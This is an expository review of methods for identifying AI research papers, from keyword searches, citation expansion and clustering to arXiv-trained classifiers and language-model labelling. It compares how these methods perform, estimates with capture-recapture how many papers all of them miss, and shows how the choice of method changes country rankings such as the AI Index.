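Citation expansion starts from a seed, a small set of papers that clearly belong to the field, and adds others that share its references. Michel Zitt and Elise Bassecoulard published an influential version for nanoscience in 2006. It has three steps:

1. With the help of experts, they ran a keyword search designed for high precision. The papers it found were the seed.
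2. From the seed's reference lists, they picked out a core of cited works that were specific to the field.
3. They searched the whole database for papers that cited enough of the core, whatever words those papers used.

The seed contained about 122,000 publications and the final corpus 178,000, so citations added 56,000, or 46%.

The cited works have to be specific to the field because authors in many fields cite the same general works. Nanoscientists and psychologists may both cite the same statistics textbook, so citing it does not show what a paper is about. The analyst therefore sets a minimum number or proportion of references to the core. If the minimum were one-fifth, a paper with 30 references would need six to works in the core. A paper with only five would be excluded, even if it was on the same subject.

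Zitt explains why he and Bassecoulard used words before citations. They used words in the step that people supervise because experts can easily judge a list of search terms. They used citations in the automatic step because an ambiguous word can bring in thousands of unrelated papers, while a reference nearly always points to one work. He adds that better retrieval software has weakened the case against using words to expand a query automatically.

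Expanding the seed into the final corpus, the third step, reversed the ranking of four prominent subjects by their share of nanoscience. In the seed, materials science had the largest share, followed by applied physics, condensed matter physics and physical chemistry.

The analyst also has to decide when to stop, since a looser threshold always adds more papers. Zitt describes one solution, from a study of genomics with Laurens and Bassecoulard. The expansion can continue until the papers it adds are no more relevant than the least relevant tenth of the seed. This makes the threshold less arbitrary, but faults in the keyword search carry over, because a seed that includes irrelevant papers sets a looser threshold.

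Citation expansion can find a paper that uses none of the search terms if it draws on the same literature as the seed papers. It works poorly for papers with few references, and it can miss a community that cites only its own work. Chen and colleagues probably missed legal scholars for this reason when they selected big data papers by citation.

Access to citation data used to be another obstacle. In 2007, perhaps a dozen institutions in the world had the complete citation links in Web of Science, but now anyone can download the links in OpenAlex.

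### Research clusters

A clustering program divides a whole database into groups without starting from a seed, so that the papers in each group cite one another more than they cite papers in other groups. Someone must then decide which groups are about AI, because the program does not use a definition of any field.

CSET's Map of Science groups papers into clusters by their citations, but it identifies AI clusters from the words in the papers' titles and abstracts. A classifier trained on arXiv papers labels English papers published since 2010, and keyword patterns label Chinese ones. CSET then calculates the percentage of AI papers in each cluster and highlights clusters with 10% or more. It recommends using only clusters that are no more than 20 years old and in which at least half of the papers have a label.

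A threshold of 10% is useful for showing where scientists apply AI, but not for counting AI papers. Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 papers on chest X-rays, of which 150 use AI. A 10% threshold would count the whole cluster as AI, adding 850 irrelevant papers to the corpus. Requiring most of the cluster's papers to be about AI would exclude all 150 relevant ones.

The nanoscience study shows how large the loss can be. Muñoz-Écija and colleagues ran a long keyword query that returned about a million publications from 2000 to 2016, scattered across 3,433 of the more than 4,000 clusters in a Leiden University classification. The query matched at least 60% of a cluster's papers in only 35 cases. Those 35 clusters contained 332,739 publications, about a third as many as the query had returned. Most of the nanoscience papers were in clusters mainly about something else. AI papers in medicine, engineering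 and the social sciences may well be scattered in the same way.

Most clustering methods also put each paper in a single cluster. If hydrologists use a neural network to forecast floods, their paper cites work on both hydrology and neural networks, but it can be grouped with only one of them. Zitt writes that forcing this choice favours precision over recall.

Clustering has the advantage of covering everything in the database. A keyword search can miss a whole branch of a field because nobody thought of its terms, whereas a map would show speech recognition as a group even if nobody had thought of "hidden Markov model". Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, agree that clusters help to find research that does not use the exact terms, but caution that clusters "do not neatly correspond to specific topics" and work unevenly as a search tool.

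Grouping papers by shared words gives results similar to grouping them by shared references, but not identical. Zitt and two colleagues divided one set of nanoscience papers into 50 clusters by shared references and into another 50 by shared vocabulary. Clusters of one kind mostly overlapped heavily with just a few of the other kind, and a set of genomics papers gave similar results. Zitt calls the agreement strong, but not strong enough for one kind of clustering to suffice. He expects the results to agree best for dense, isolated specialties, which are also the easiest for a keyword search to find.

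### OpenAlex topics

OpenAlex gives its users ready-made clusters of publications, called topics. These began as a classification by the Centre for Science and Technology Studies at Leiden University. According to *Classification of research publications based on data from OpenAlex*, the classification used a November 2023 copy of OpenAlex and covers 71 million papers and book chapters from 2000 to 2023, connected by 1.7 billion citation links. Leiden Madtrics' *An open approach for classifying research publications* reports 4,521 clusters at the finest level, 917 at the middle level and 20 at the broadest. Each publication was in exactly one cluster per level.

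At this point a cluster is only a list of papers, so OpenAlex had a language model write a name and description for each cluster. The current list has 4,516 topics. OpenAlex explains that it uses the same categories as Scopus for the levels above topics, but applies them to individual works instead of journals. A radiology journal can therefore contain papers from several subfields.

The clusters do not cover works published before 2000 or after 2023, or works without citation links. OpenAlex assigns topics to these works with a classifier, a version of the language model Qwen3-8B. The classifier selects from the list of topics based on a work's title, abstract and the name of its journal or repository. OpenAlex trained it on two million works that another language model had labelled. OpenAlex's *Topics* describes a version that also used citations.

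The topics came from citations, but OpenAlex now largely uses words to assign papers to them. This lets it classify a paper on the day it appears, before anyone has cited it. However, a paper with a vague abstract can end up in the wrong topic, even if its reference list would have made the subject obvious.

Topic names also affect which papers are included, because an analyst building an AI corpus has to choose topics from the list. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) reports that a language model given a basic prompt and a cluster summary can write a label much like an expert's. But a mixed cluster can have more than one reasonable name. A model might call the X-ray cluster "Chest radiography" or "Deep learning in medical imaging", and an analyst looking for AI would probably select it only under the second name.

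Smaller clusters reduce this problem because each one mixes fewer subjects. *A large-scale, granular topic classification system for scientific documents* presents a system with more than 29,000 topics, which gives an analyst over six times as many to choose from. The system also combines citation clusters with language processing and uses a classifier for new papers.

### Training a classifier on arXiv's labels

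Dunham and colleagues wanted a definition of AI that would change with the field, without experts having to revise a list of terms. They based it on arXiv's subject tags and counted a paper as AI if it had at least one of six tags: artificial intelligence, computation and language, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems or robotics.

From 2010 to 2019, authors posted 1,060,321 papers on arXiv, and 107,380 of them had one of the six tags. Dunham and colleagues used 80% of the papers to train a classifier and the rest to adjust and test it. They used SciBERT, a language model already trained on scientific papers, to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers. The classifier then learned which patterns in those numbers went with the AI tags. On the test papers, the classifier's F1 score was 0.84, compared with 0.55 for their own list of 100 search terms.

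The classifier still depends on words, but no single word decides the result. A paper that proves a theorem about greedy algorithms can qualify because its abstract resembles those of other machine-learning papers, while a paper that mentions neural networks once in passing can be excluded. The drawback is that nobody can identify the term that caused a paper to be included, so an expert who disagrees with the result has to dispute the training data.

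Analysts can change the definition by changing the tags. Dunham and colleagues left out two neighbouring subjects, information retrieval, and neural and evolutionary computing. About 40% of the papers in each were in the corpus anyway, because their authors had also chosen one of the six tags. Based on the published counts, including both subjects would have added about 3,800 papers whose main subject was one of the two, an increase of 3.5%.

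The six tags also include some of the older AI that Liu and colleagues' hit ratio worked against. arXiv's artificial intelligence tag covers expert systems, theorem proving, knowledge representation and planning, because vision, language, robotics and machine learning have their own tags. But only 8,941 papers had it as their main subject, compared with 30,175 for machine learning and 28,309 for computer vision, so the classifier had far fewer examples of this older work to learn from.

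The papers are also unevenly spread over time. Toney-Wails and colleagues used a later copy of arXiv, in which 80% of the AI papers were from 2018 onwards. A model trained mostly on recent papers may not recognise AI research from 2010, even though it is in the same language.

Applying the classifier outside arXiv is a larger risk. Dunham and colleagues wanted to use it on 26.7 million Web of Science publications, many from disciplines that barely appear on arXiv. About half of the arXiv papers were in physics and another quarter in mathematics, so the classifier mostly learned to tell AI from those subjects. It had little chance to learn how a sociologist's interviews about machine learning differ from an engineer's experiments with it.

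Most Web of Science papers have no arXiv tags, so Dunham and colleagues checked the results against journals. A model for the artificial intelligence tag accepted 96% of the articles in the *Journal of AI Research*, which suggests that it works well for AI journals. Dunham and colleagues claim only that the method can work for the broad fields that arXiv covers.

### Elsevier's weighted terms

Dunham and colleagues describe how Elsevier's team chose and scored the terms for its classifier. The team collected some 800,000 candidates from course syllabi, textbooks, patents and AI news, and cut them to 797. It then asked outside experts to comment, but they could not agree on a set of terms broad enough to cover the field but specific enough to AI. Elsevier's own experts therefore scored the terms, and the outside experts labelled publications instead.

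Asking experts to judge papers rather than search terms is sensible, because experts who disagree about whether "pattern recognition" belongs on a list of terms may still agree about whether a particular paper belongs to the field.

The classifier learns from the labelled papers how much weight to give the high- and low-scoring terms in a title and abstract. An analyst no longer has to decide whether one weak term is enough, or whether three weak terms equal one strong one. This can improve precision considerably, but papers that contain none of the 797 terms never reach the classifier.

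### Similarity to a Wikipedia article

A field can also be represented by a description. Aiken and colleagues took the Wikipedia article on each of 1,108 fields, added text from the works it cited, and turned the result into a list of 250 numbers. They did the same with the title and abstract of each of 207 million publications. They then measured how close each publication was to each field by cosine similarity:

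Similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

a and b are the two lists of numbers, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and the bars stand for the length of each list as a vector. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Aiken and colleagues gave each publication its three highest-scoring fields at each level of a hierarchy, even when none of them fit well. They warn that the labels are not directly comparable across fields, so a paper with biology as a top field may not be as relevant to biology as a paper with computer science as a top field is to computer science. The labels are therefore more useful for describing a paper than for counting AI papers. The definition of each field also depends on what Wikipedia's editors wrote.

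### Labels from language models

A language model can also label papers directly. Toney-Wails and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 the titles and abstracts of arXiv papers and asked whether each belonged to AI or machine-learning research. GPT-3.5 labelled 5,000 papers, and GPT-4, which cost about 20 times as much to use, labelled 2,500. With the best prompts, GPT-3.5's labels matched arXiv's tags on 92% of the papers and GPT-4's on 94%.

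These percentages are less impressive than they look, because most arXiv papers are not about AI. About 16% of papers in the full dataset had one of the six tags. If the samples had the same mix, labelling every paper "Non-AI" would have been right about 84% of the time.

GPT-3.5's accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. It was 76% to 79% with a basic prompt, and rose to 91% when the prompt added that some papers might not be exactly AI and that the model should use the AI label only if it was confident. Telling the model that it was a reader, a researcher or an expert in the subject made almost no difference. GPT-4 scored at least 91% with every prompt. Toney-Wails and colleagues suspect that it may have memorised some of the arXiv papers and their tags, which are public.

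Labelling a whole database this way would have been expensive, so they used GPT to create training data. GPT labelled about 76,000 OpenAlex publications, only 1,840 of them as AI, and they trained a smaller classifier on these labels. They then compared this classifier with one trained on arXiv's tags by running both on about 51,000 papers from the 13 conferences that Schoeberl and colleagues had also studied. The GPT-trained classifier labelled 82% of these papers as AI, and the arXiv-trained one labelled 73%.

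Toney-Wails and colleagues call these percentages accuracy, but the test measured only recall because they treated every conference paper as AI. A classifier that accepted every paper would have scored 100%. In a set of OpenAlex papers held out from training, GPT had rejected about 30% of the papers that the GPT-trained classifier accepted. The classifier's lead on the conference papers may therefore come partly from accepting papers more readily.

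The two classifiers also learned different definitions. At SIGIR, an information retrieval conference, the GPT-trained classifier accepted 59% of the papers and the arXiv-trained one 21%. The lower figure partly reflects the training data, because the six arXiv tags leave out information retrieval. At the World Wide Web conference, the figures were 45% and 21%. These two conferences supplied 7% of the papers but accounted for more than a quarter of the GPT-trained classifier's lead in accepted papers. At AAAI, a general AI conference, the classifiers accepted almost equal shares, 89% and 88%.

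The GPT-trained classifier might still be better for a general database because its examples of papers that are not about AI came from all of science, while the arXiv-trained classifier's came only from the subjects on arXiv. The GPT-trained classifier's labels came from a model instead of from the authors, but its examples were closer to the papers it would sort.

GPT also gave a number between 0 and 1 with each label. For papers that GPT-4 had correctly rejected, the median was 0.95, so the number apparently reflected confidence in the label rather than the probability that the paper was about AI. An analyst who ranked papers by this number would put many of the clearest rejections at the top.

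Aiken and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to identify papers on two subjects that have no convenient arXiv tag, the development of large language models and the design and manufacture of chips. They first had Gemini summarise each title and abstract in a sentence that covered the motivation, the problem and the methods. They then used a second prompt to have it classify the summary. The summary step should help exclude papers that mention language models only as background, because a good summary leaves the background out. However, the summary may also leave out a method that plays a small part in the work.

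They identified 58,764 publications on language-model development since 2010. In a random sample that they labelled by hand, precision was 88% and recall was 100%. For chips, precision was 86% but recall was only 73%. They used hand-labelled papers only to develop the prompts and test the results, so they needed far fewer than they would have needed to train a classifier.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. OpenAlex's topic classifier and Castro-Torres and colleagues' 2026 study of AI methods in scientific papers already use newer models for similar work. A better model will make fewer mistakes in reading an abstract, but it still needs a definition of what the analyst wants to count. *AI on AI* asked the models whether a paper belonged to "the field of AI/ML research" without defining that field,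 which left them to decide whether applications count.

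## Which method finds AI research best, and how can anyone tell?

Schoeberl and colleagues compared four ways of finding AI papers: CSET's list of English and Chinese search terms, field-of-study scores based on Wikipedia articles, citation clusters, and a classifier trained on arXiv's subject tags. The classifier came first or tied for first on every measure. But the test favoured it in several ways, and no test has covered the whole of science.

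### CSET's test of four methods

The researchers used two benchmarks. One was the 88,305 papers from 13 leading conferences, all of which they treated as AI research. The other was arXiv, where tags also identify papers that are not about AI, so they could measure precision as well as recall. For the field-of-study method, they counted a paper as AI if artificial intelligence or machine learning was among its three highest-scoring subfields. For the clusters, they counted every paper in a cluster as AI if most of the cluster's labelled papers were about AI.

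| Method | Recall, conference papers | Precision, arXiv | Recall, arXiv | F1, arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields of study | 44% | 80% | 64% | 71% |
| Keyword search | 50% | 79% | 62% | 69% |
| Research clusters | 76% | 89% | 72% | 80% |
| arXiv classifier | 81% | 89% | 87% | 88% |

The keyword search missed about 44,000 of the conference papers. On arXiv it missed 38% of the AI papers, nearly three times as many as the classifier, and returned more irrelevant papers.

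The classifier found nearly twice as many of the conference papers as the field-of-study scores did, although each method selected about 2.7 million papers from a much larger collection covering all of science. The classifier's lead therefore does not come from selecting more papers overall, which matters because a method could score well on the conference papers by accepting almost anything.

### Why the test favours the classifier

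Schoeberl and colleagues trained the classifier on arXiv's tags and tested it against the tags of papers they had held out of the training data. The score therefore shows that the classifier learned to predict arXiv's tags for new papers, but not that those tags are the right definition of AI.

The keyword list and the test define AI differently. The list includes "information retrieval" and "evolutionary algorithm", but the six arXiv tags that the test counted as AI leave out both subjects. If the keyword search returned a paper on search engines that had none of the six tags, the test counted it as an error, even though CSET's analysts had deliberately put "information retrieval" on the list. Some of the keyword search's apparent errors are therefore disagreements about what AI includes.

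The clusters also benefited from arXiv's tags, because CSET used an earlier version of the classifier to decide which English papers in each cluster were about AI. Of the four methods, only the two with the best scores depend on those tags.

The classifier's training data included many of the papers in the conference test, so the test is less independent than it looks, even though reviewers chose the papers. In the later test by Toney-Wails and colleagues, a classifier trained on arXiv found 73% of the papers from the same conferences. It accepted only 70% of the papers from ICML, a machine-learning conference, and 68% of those from IJCAI, a general AI conference. Leaving out SIGIR and the World Wide Web conference, where many papers are arguably not about AI, would raise the overall share from 73% to 77%.

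How well a language model finds AI papers depends heavily on the labels used to train it. When Toney-Wails and colleagues trained the same model on two sets of labels, it found 82% of the conference papers with GPT's labels but only 48% with OpenAlex's automatic labels. The amount of training data does not explain the gap, because the GPT-labelled set had fewer examples of AI papers.

arXiv and the leading conferences also represent only part of AI research, so error rates measured there may not hold elsewhere. About 16% of arXiv papers have one of the six tags. Given that share, the keyword search's precision and recall imply that it wrongly matched about 3% of the other papers. At the same rate, it would have wrongly matched about 2.2 million papers in the larger collection, where it returned only 2.5 million in total. Nearly nine in ten of its results would have been irrelevant. The true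 error rate there is probably much lower, because a paper on medieval history is less likely to contain AI terms than a paper on statistics. But Schoeberl and colleagues had no labels for the larger collection and could not measure it.

### How little the methods agree

The larger collection has 72.6 million publications from every field, all from 2010 or later. Each publication cites or is cited by at least one other. Every method identified between 2% and 4% of the collection as AI research.

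About five million publications counted as AI under at least one of the four methods, and 2.6 million under two or more. (Schoeberl and colleagues' other percentages imply that the 2.6 million should be nearer 2.8 million.) Only about 595,000, or 12% of the five million, counted as AI under all four.

Each method selected some papers that no other method did: 28% of the keyword results, 23% of the classifier's, 22% of those from fields of study and 10% of those from clusters. These papers are not necessarily errors. For example, the classifier works only on English text, so it could not have found a paper in Chinese.

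*AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* (Murdick, Dunham and Melot, 2020) had earlier found similar disagreement among three methods applied to English-language articles from 2010 to 2019. CSET's classifier selected 1.73 million articles, Elsevier's combination of keywords and a classifier selected 1.42 million, and CSET's keywords selected 1.08 million. The three methods agreed on 504,000 articles, or 18.8% of those that at least one selected. Even among the most cited 1% of articles, they agreed on only 32%.

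### Tests with other labels

Dunham and colleagues compared the same three methods on arXiv papers in 2020. The keyword search had a precision of 0.76, a recall of 0.43 and an F1 score of 0.55. The paper's introduction gives the Elsevier method an F1 score of 0.66, but the precision and recall in its table, 0.74 and 0.49, imply a score of 0.59, so weighting the terms helped only slightly. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.84. This test also used arXiv's tags to judge a classifier that had learned from them.

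*An ensemble approach for research article classification* (Lu et al., 2024) used human judgements instead. Lu et al. collected 2.49 million Web of Science articles with a very broad search and had two computer science students label a sample of 4,000. The students followed a written definition of AI, and an AI expert settled the disagreements they could not resolve by discussion. Lu et al. then tested Liu and colleagues' query, the Web of Science category for AI, and their own method, which combines a language model with keywords and subject categories.

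| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science AI category | 93.4% | 32.5% | 48.2% |
| Liu and colleagues' query | 98.0% | 66.9% | 79.5% |
| Lu et al.'s combined method | 91.5% | 97.3% | 94.3% |

Liu and colleagues' query was the most precise of the three, but it missed a third of the AI papers. CSET's keywords had missed slightly more than a third of those on arXiv. The two lists differ a great deal, and so do the benchmark sets, which makes it more likely that low recall is a general weakness of keyword searches.

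The combined method's recall of 97.3% applies only to articles that the broad search had already found. To check that search, Lu et al. ran their method on 2,500 random Web of Science articles. It labelled 110 as AI, and the broad search had found 105 of those. If the broad search finds about 95% of AI articles and the combined method recognises 97% of those, overall recall is about 93%. That could be too high, because nobody read the 2,500 articles to look for AI papers the method had missed.

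The students' definition also affected the scores. It required "some form of statistical learning", which would exclude a program that proves theorems from fixed rules. Yet Lu et al.'s keyword list includes "ant colony optimization", a search technique modelled on how ants find food, which does not involve statistical learning in the usual sense. They accepted a keyword only if all 20 articles they sampled for it were about AI, so they must have applied the definition more loosely than its wording suggests.

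### The case for keywords

Schoeberl and colleagues recommend their classifier for English text but keywords for Chinese. They accept that using different methods is inconsistent, but they prioritize performance. They did not test the Chinese search, however, and they advise checking its output carefully because of the English results.

Keywords are also easier to check and change than a classifier, whose users cannot remove one subject by deleting a line. A reader of *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* who does not consider image processing to be AI can see that the term matched 579,306 papers and rerun the search without it.

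Another reason to use keywords is that they require fewer resources. Aiken and colleagues write that the alternatives require subject experts, engineers and a lot of data and computing power, which many researchers do not have. CSET has reduced this problem by publishing its classifiers' labels for OpenAlex papers, so analysts don't have to build their own classifiers, but the labels cover only the subjects CSET has chosen. Training on arXiv's tags also works less well for some subjects, such as cybersecurity, where CSET's classifier has an F1 score of 0.77.

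The work of updating a keyword list is harder to avoid. Schoeberl and colleagues tried two less laborious ways of updating CSET's list, but the terms that analysts had chosen by hand in 2019 and 2020 performed better.

### Estimating how many papers every method missed

Nobody can list the AI papers that all the methods missed, but researchers can estimate how many there are from the overlap between two methods. This technique, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to an 1896 study of fish. Suppose a biologist marks 100 fish, releases them and later catches 50, of which 10 have marks. A fifth of the second catch is marked, so the 100 marked fish are probably about a fifth of the population, which would then be about 500.

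For papers, let n1 and n2 be the numbers that two methods find, and m the number that both find. The estimated total is:

N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

Loe and Jensen (2015), in *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture*, tried this on two literature reviews from 2007 about finding communities in networks. One cited 43 relevant papers and the other 55, with 20 in common, so the estimated total was 43 × 55 ÷ 20, or about 118. A much longer review from 2010 cited 112 papers on the subject from before 2008, close to the estimate.

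The same calculation works with CSET's figures. The keyword search found 2.49 million papers and the classifier 2.71 million. The classifier also found 55% of the keyword results, or 1.37 million. The estimated total is 2.49 × 2.71 ÷ 1.37, or about 4.9 million AI papers. The two methods together found 3.8 million, so both would have missed about 1.1 million.

This estimate implies that the classifier's recall is 55%, far below the 87% it achieved on arXiv. The classifier may be much worse outside arXiv, or many of the keyword results it rejected may not be about AI. The overlap alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

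The formula assumes that the two methods are independent, that all papers are equally easy to find and that every paper found is relevant. None of these assumptions holds here.

#### When the methods miss the same papers

The keyword search and the classifier both use titles and abstracts, so a vague abstract can cause both to miss a paper. Suppose there are 1,000 AI papers, half with clear abstracts and half with vague ones, and each method finds 90% of the clear ones and 10% of the vague ones. Each method then finds 500 papers, and about 410 of them are found by both. The estimated total is 500 × 500 ÷ 410, or about 610, which is nearly 400 too low. Webster and Kemp warn that a group of hard-to-find papers makes both searches look more complete than they are.

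Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate the number of cases of a disease from overlapping registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the estimate is too low if cases in one source are more likely to be in the other, and too high if they are less likely to be. Detecting this dependence requires at least one more source.

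CSET's test had four methods, so the calculation can be repeated for every pair.

| Pair of methods | Estimated number of AI papers |
|---|---|
| Keywords and fields of study | 5.5 million |
| Keywords and clusters | 5.0 million |
| Keywords and classifier | 4.9 million |
| Fields of study and classifier | 4.8 million |
| Fields of study and clusters | 4.2 million |
| Classifier and clusters | 3.9 million |

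The classifier and the clusters together give the lowest estimate, as expected, because CSET used an earlier version of the classifier to label the clusters. That estimate is about a million below the number of papers that at least one of the four methods selected. Either the dependence between the classifier and the clusters made the estimate too low, or at least a million of the selected papers are not about AI, or both.

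#### When some of the papers are irrelevant

Irrelevant papers usually push the estimate up. Suppose again that there are 1,000 AI papers and two independent methods each find 500 of them, with 250 in common. The estimate is 500 × 500 ÷ 250, or 1,000. If each method also returns 100 irrelevant papers, with none in common, the estimate rises to 600 × 600 ÷ 250, or 1,440. If both return the same 100 irrelevant papers, it rises only to about 1,029.

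An analyst can correct for this by estimating how many of the papers are relevant before applying the formula. If 79% of the keyword results and 89% of the classifier's results were relevant, as on arXiv, and every paper found by both was relevant, the estimate would drop from 4.9 million to about 3.5 million. Those percentages may differ in the larger collection, so someone would have to read a sample of its papers. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* combined capture-recapture with this kind of checking to estimate whooping cough cases. The researchers still had to adjust for dependence, because all their sources were related.

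Dependence between the methods probably lowers the estimate of 4.9 million, and irrelevant papers probably raise it, so it could be too low or too high. It is best used as a sign that two methods may have missed a great many papers, not as a count of AI research.

Reading a random sample of the papers that no method selected would be a more direct check, but a precise estimate would require a very large sample. CSET's four methods left about 67.6 million papers unselected. If someone read 1,000 of them and found 10 about AI, the 95% interval for the share about AI would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%, or about 370,000 to 1.2 million missed papers.

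### Does AI research have a correct boundary?

To measure recall, analysts must decide which papers a perfect method would find. Some write as if the field had a correct boundary that better methods can approximate. Lu et al. call their hand-labelled papers the "ground truth" and aim to identify papers accurately. Toney-Wails and colleagues use the same term for arXiv's tags, although they also say AI has no widely accepted definition.

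This view has some merit, because many cases are not in dispute. A paper that proposes a new way to train neural networks is AI research, and a paper that uses logistic regression to link smoking to heart disease is not. Liu and colleagues relied on a boundary that came from neither list when they criticised WIPO's keyword list for returning so many medical papers. Without such a boundary, nobody could say that a search's results were wrong.

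Others hold that a definition of AI research can be right only for a particular purpose. Murdick and colleagues write that "the appropriate definitional choices depend on the analysis required" and do not argue for a universal definition. They note that people could reasonably disagree even about which experts a classifier should learn from. According to Toney-Wails and colleagues, the computer scientist Roger Schank argued as early as 1987 that the definition of AI depends on a researcher's goals and methods.

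*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) uses the OECD's definition of AI research so that its results can be compared with the OECD's published statistics. It counts a paper on computer vision or speech recognition only if OpenAlex also labels it as artificial intelligence or machine learning. This leaves out some applied work, but a more accurate classifier would be worse for this purpose because its counts would not be comparable with the OECD's.

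Analysts can use this view to excuse almost any result. An analyst whose search misses most computer vision papers could say that the purpose did not require them. To prevent this, the analyst has to state the purpose and the definition before seeing the results, and then test the search against papers that people have labelled using that definition.

The two views differ most over borderline papers. It would make sense to speak of a correct boundary if well-informed people with the same written definition usually agreed about these papers, but the limited evidence suggests they don't. Elsevier's outside experts could not agree on a set of search terms, and Lu et al.'s students needed discussions with the researchers to bring their judgements closer together. Dunham and colleagues expected labelling papers for a narrower subject, such as computer vision, to be much easier than labelling them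 for AI as a whole.

So it is reasonable to treat some papers as clearly AI research and the inclusion of papers at the field's edges as a choice. CSET's classifier is the best of the four methods for finding English papers like those that computer scientists post on arXiv. But it misses 30% of the papers at a machine-learning conference, which is an error whatever the purpose of the search. The ranking could be quite different for a research council looking for experts on AI and employment, because neither of CSET's benchmark sets was designed to include their work.

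## How does the method change which countries appear to lead?

Analysts who rank countries by AI research decide which papers count as AI, which documents to search, and whether to count papers, citations or only the most cited papers. Readers often confuse these choices, and CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* warns that each can change which country seems to be ahead. Published rankings usually differ in several of them at once, but Schoeberl and colleagues varied only which papers counted as AI, by running their four methods on the same collection of publications.

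### One collection, four methods

| Method | China | United States | EU | Country unknown | Papers with Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 44% | 13% | 14% | 18% | 26% |
| Fields of study | 41% | 13% | 14% | 20% | 21% |
| arXiv classifier | 38% | 14% | 16% | 18% | 19% |
| Research clusters | 35% | 13% | 15% | 22% | 16% |

A paper counts towards China's total if at least one author has a Chinese affiliation. China comes first under every method, but its share varies by nine percentage points, while the US share hardly changes. China has 3.4 times as many AI papers as the United States when keywords are used to identify them, and 2.7 times as many when the classifier or the clusters are used.

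Language coverage probably explains much of the variation, because China's share falls as the share of papers with a Chinese title or abstract falls. The keyword search included Chinese terms, whereas the classifier reads only English. The field-of-study scores also came from English text. For papers without it, CSET could estimate scores for only one in five, by averaging the scores of papers linked to them by citations. Clusters can include papers in any language, and they brought in relatively more papers in neither English nor Chinese.

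Papers written only in Chinese can explain only part of the gap. About 96% of the keyword results had some English text, so at most 4% were only in Chinese. Removing all of those would lower China's share from 44% to about 42%, still well above the classifier's 38%. The two methods must therefore also have disagreed about papers with English abstracts. The keyword search has two chances to match a Chinese paper that has abstracts in both languages. The English list also includes broad engineering terms such as "image processing", which may match many Chinese papers that the classifier rejects. Schoeberl and colleagues did not measure errors by country, so their results do not show which share is closest to the truth.

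The papers with no known country lower every country's share. If their authors were spread across countries in the same proportions as the other authors, China's share would be about 54% by keywords and 45% by clusters. If these authors were all American, which is very unlikely, the United States would still trail China under three of the methods and would tie with China at 35% under the clusters.

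### The AI Index's changing definitions

Many people get their country figures from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Beckert and Kroll call it the standard work for such comparisons. But its figures do not form one continuous series, because HAI has changed its data provider and its definition of AI papers.

Elsevier supplied the data for the 2021 edition, using its weighted terms and classifier, and CSET supplied the data for the next editions. Beckert and Kroll write that these relied on CSET's keyword list, but CSET says in the description of its own country tracker that it identified English papers with a classifier trained on arXiv. The 2024 edition did not break down publications by country.

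Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* switched to OpenAlex. HAI took the English-language publications that OpenAlex labels as computer science and ran a program called the CSO Classifier on their titles and abstracts. The program matches text to a hierarchy of about 15,000 computer science topics, 2,369 of them related to AI. It looks for the topics' names, uses word similarity to find related topics, and removes topics that do not fit the rest. Because HAI started with computer science publications, a radiologist's paper on neural networks counts only if OpenAlex labels it as computer science. HAI acknowledges that this may leave out AI research in fields such as the social sciences.

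The new totals are much lower than earlier ones, although HAI says the figures "differ slightly". The 2022 edition counted 334,497 AI publications in 2021, according to Popular Science. The 2025 edition counted 242,740 in 2023, 27% fewer even though the field had grown. The computer science limit must have removed many applied papers, and the restriction to English removed papers that CSET had found in Chinese. The database changed at the same time, so the totals alone do not show how much of the drop came from the definition.

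Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) kept the same method, yet China's share dropped by more than five points in a year.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI publications | 242,740 | 257,890 |
| China | 23.2% | 17.8% |
| United States | 9.2% | 7.3% |
| Country unknown | 20.7% | 39.3% |
| China, without unknowns | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| United States, without unknowns | 11.6% | 12.0% |

The drop came from missing data. Excluding papers of unknown origin, China's share stayed the same and the US share rose slightly. HAI says the jump in unknowns probably reflects changes in metadata coverage. The share of Chinese AI papers from government institutions also rose from 7% to 25% in the same year, which suggests a change in the records, because Chinese research could hardly have moved out of universities that quickly.

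A count from another database gives very different results for 2024. Digital Science, which owns the Dimensions database, found about 60,000 AI publications that year, according to UKSG's *New report shows China dominates in AI research*. A news report quoted in *China tops the world in artificial intelligence publications, database analysis reveals. Really!* (2025) gives more exact figures of just over 57,000 papers, with 23,695 from China and 6,378 from the United States.

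| 2024 | AI Index | Digital Science |
|---|---|---|
| AI publications | 257,890 | Just over 57,000 |
| China | 17.8% | About 41% |
| United States | 7.3% | About 11% |
| China's output relative to the US | 2.4 times | 3.7 times |

HAI's total is more than four times as large as Digital Science's. Its shares imply at least 45,800 Chinese papers and 18,800 American ones, which is about twice Digital Science's figure for China but three times its figure for the United States. The counts probably differ partly because they define AI differently. Another Digital Science analysis, Draux's *Research on artificial intelligence*, defined AI by a standard classification of research fields. If the 2024 count did the same, it may have left out many papers that use AI but belong mainly to another field.

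### Which documents are in the database?

CSET added China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a major source of Chinese-language scholarship, to its collection. CSET's *Counting AI Research* warns that counts with and without CNKI may differ.

Two of CSET's results suggest how large the effect can be. In the comparison of four methods, the classifier gave China 38% of AI papers and the United States 14%. *The state of global AI research*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), gives China 25% and the United States 18% for 2017 to 2022, with both counts covering only papers with some English text. If all the classifier's results with Chinese text came from China, removing them would change its shares to about 23% and 17%, close to ETO's figures.

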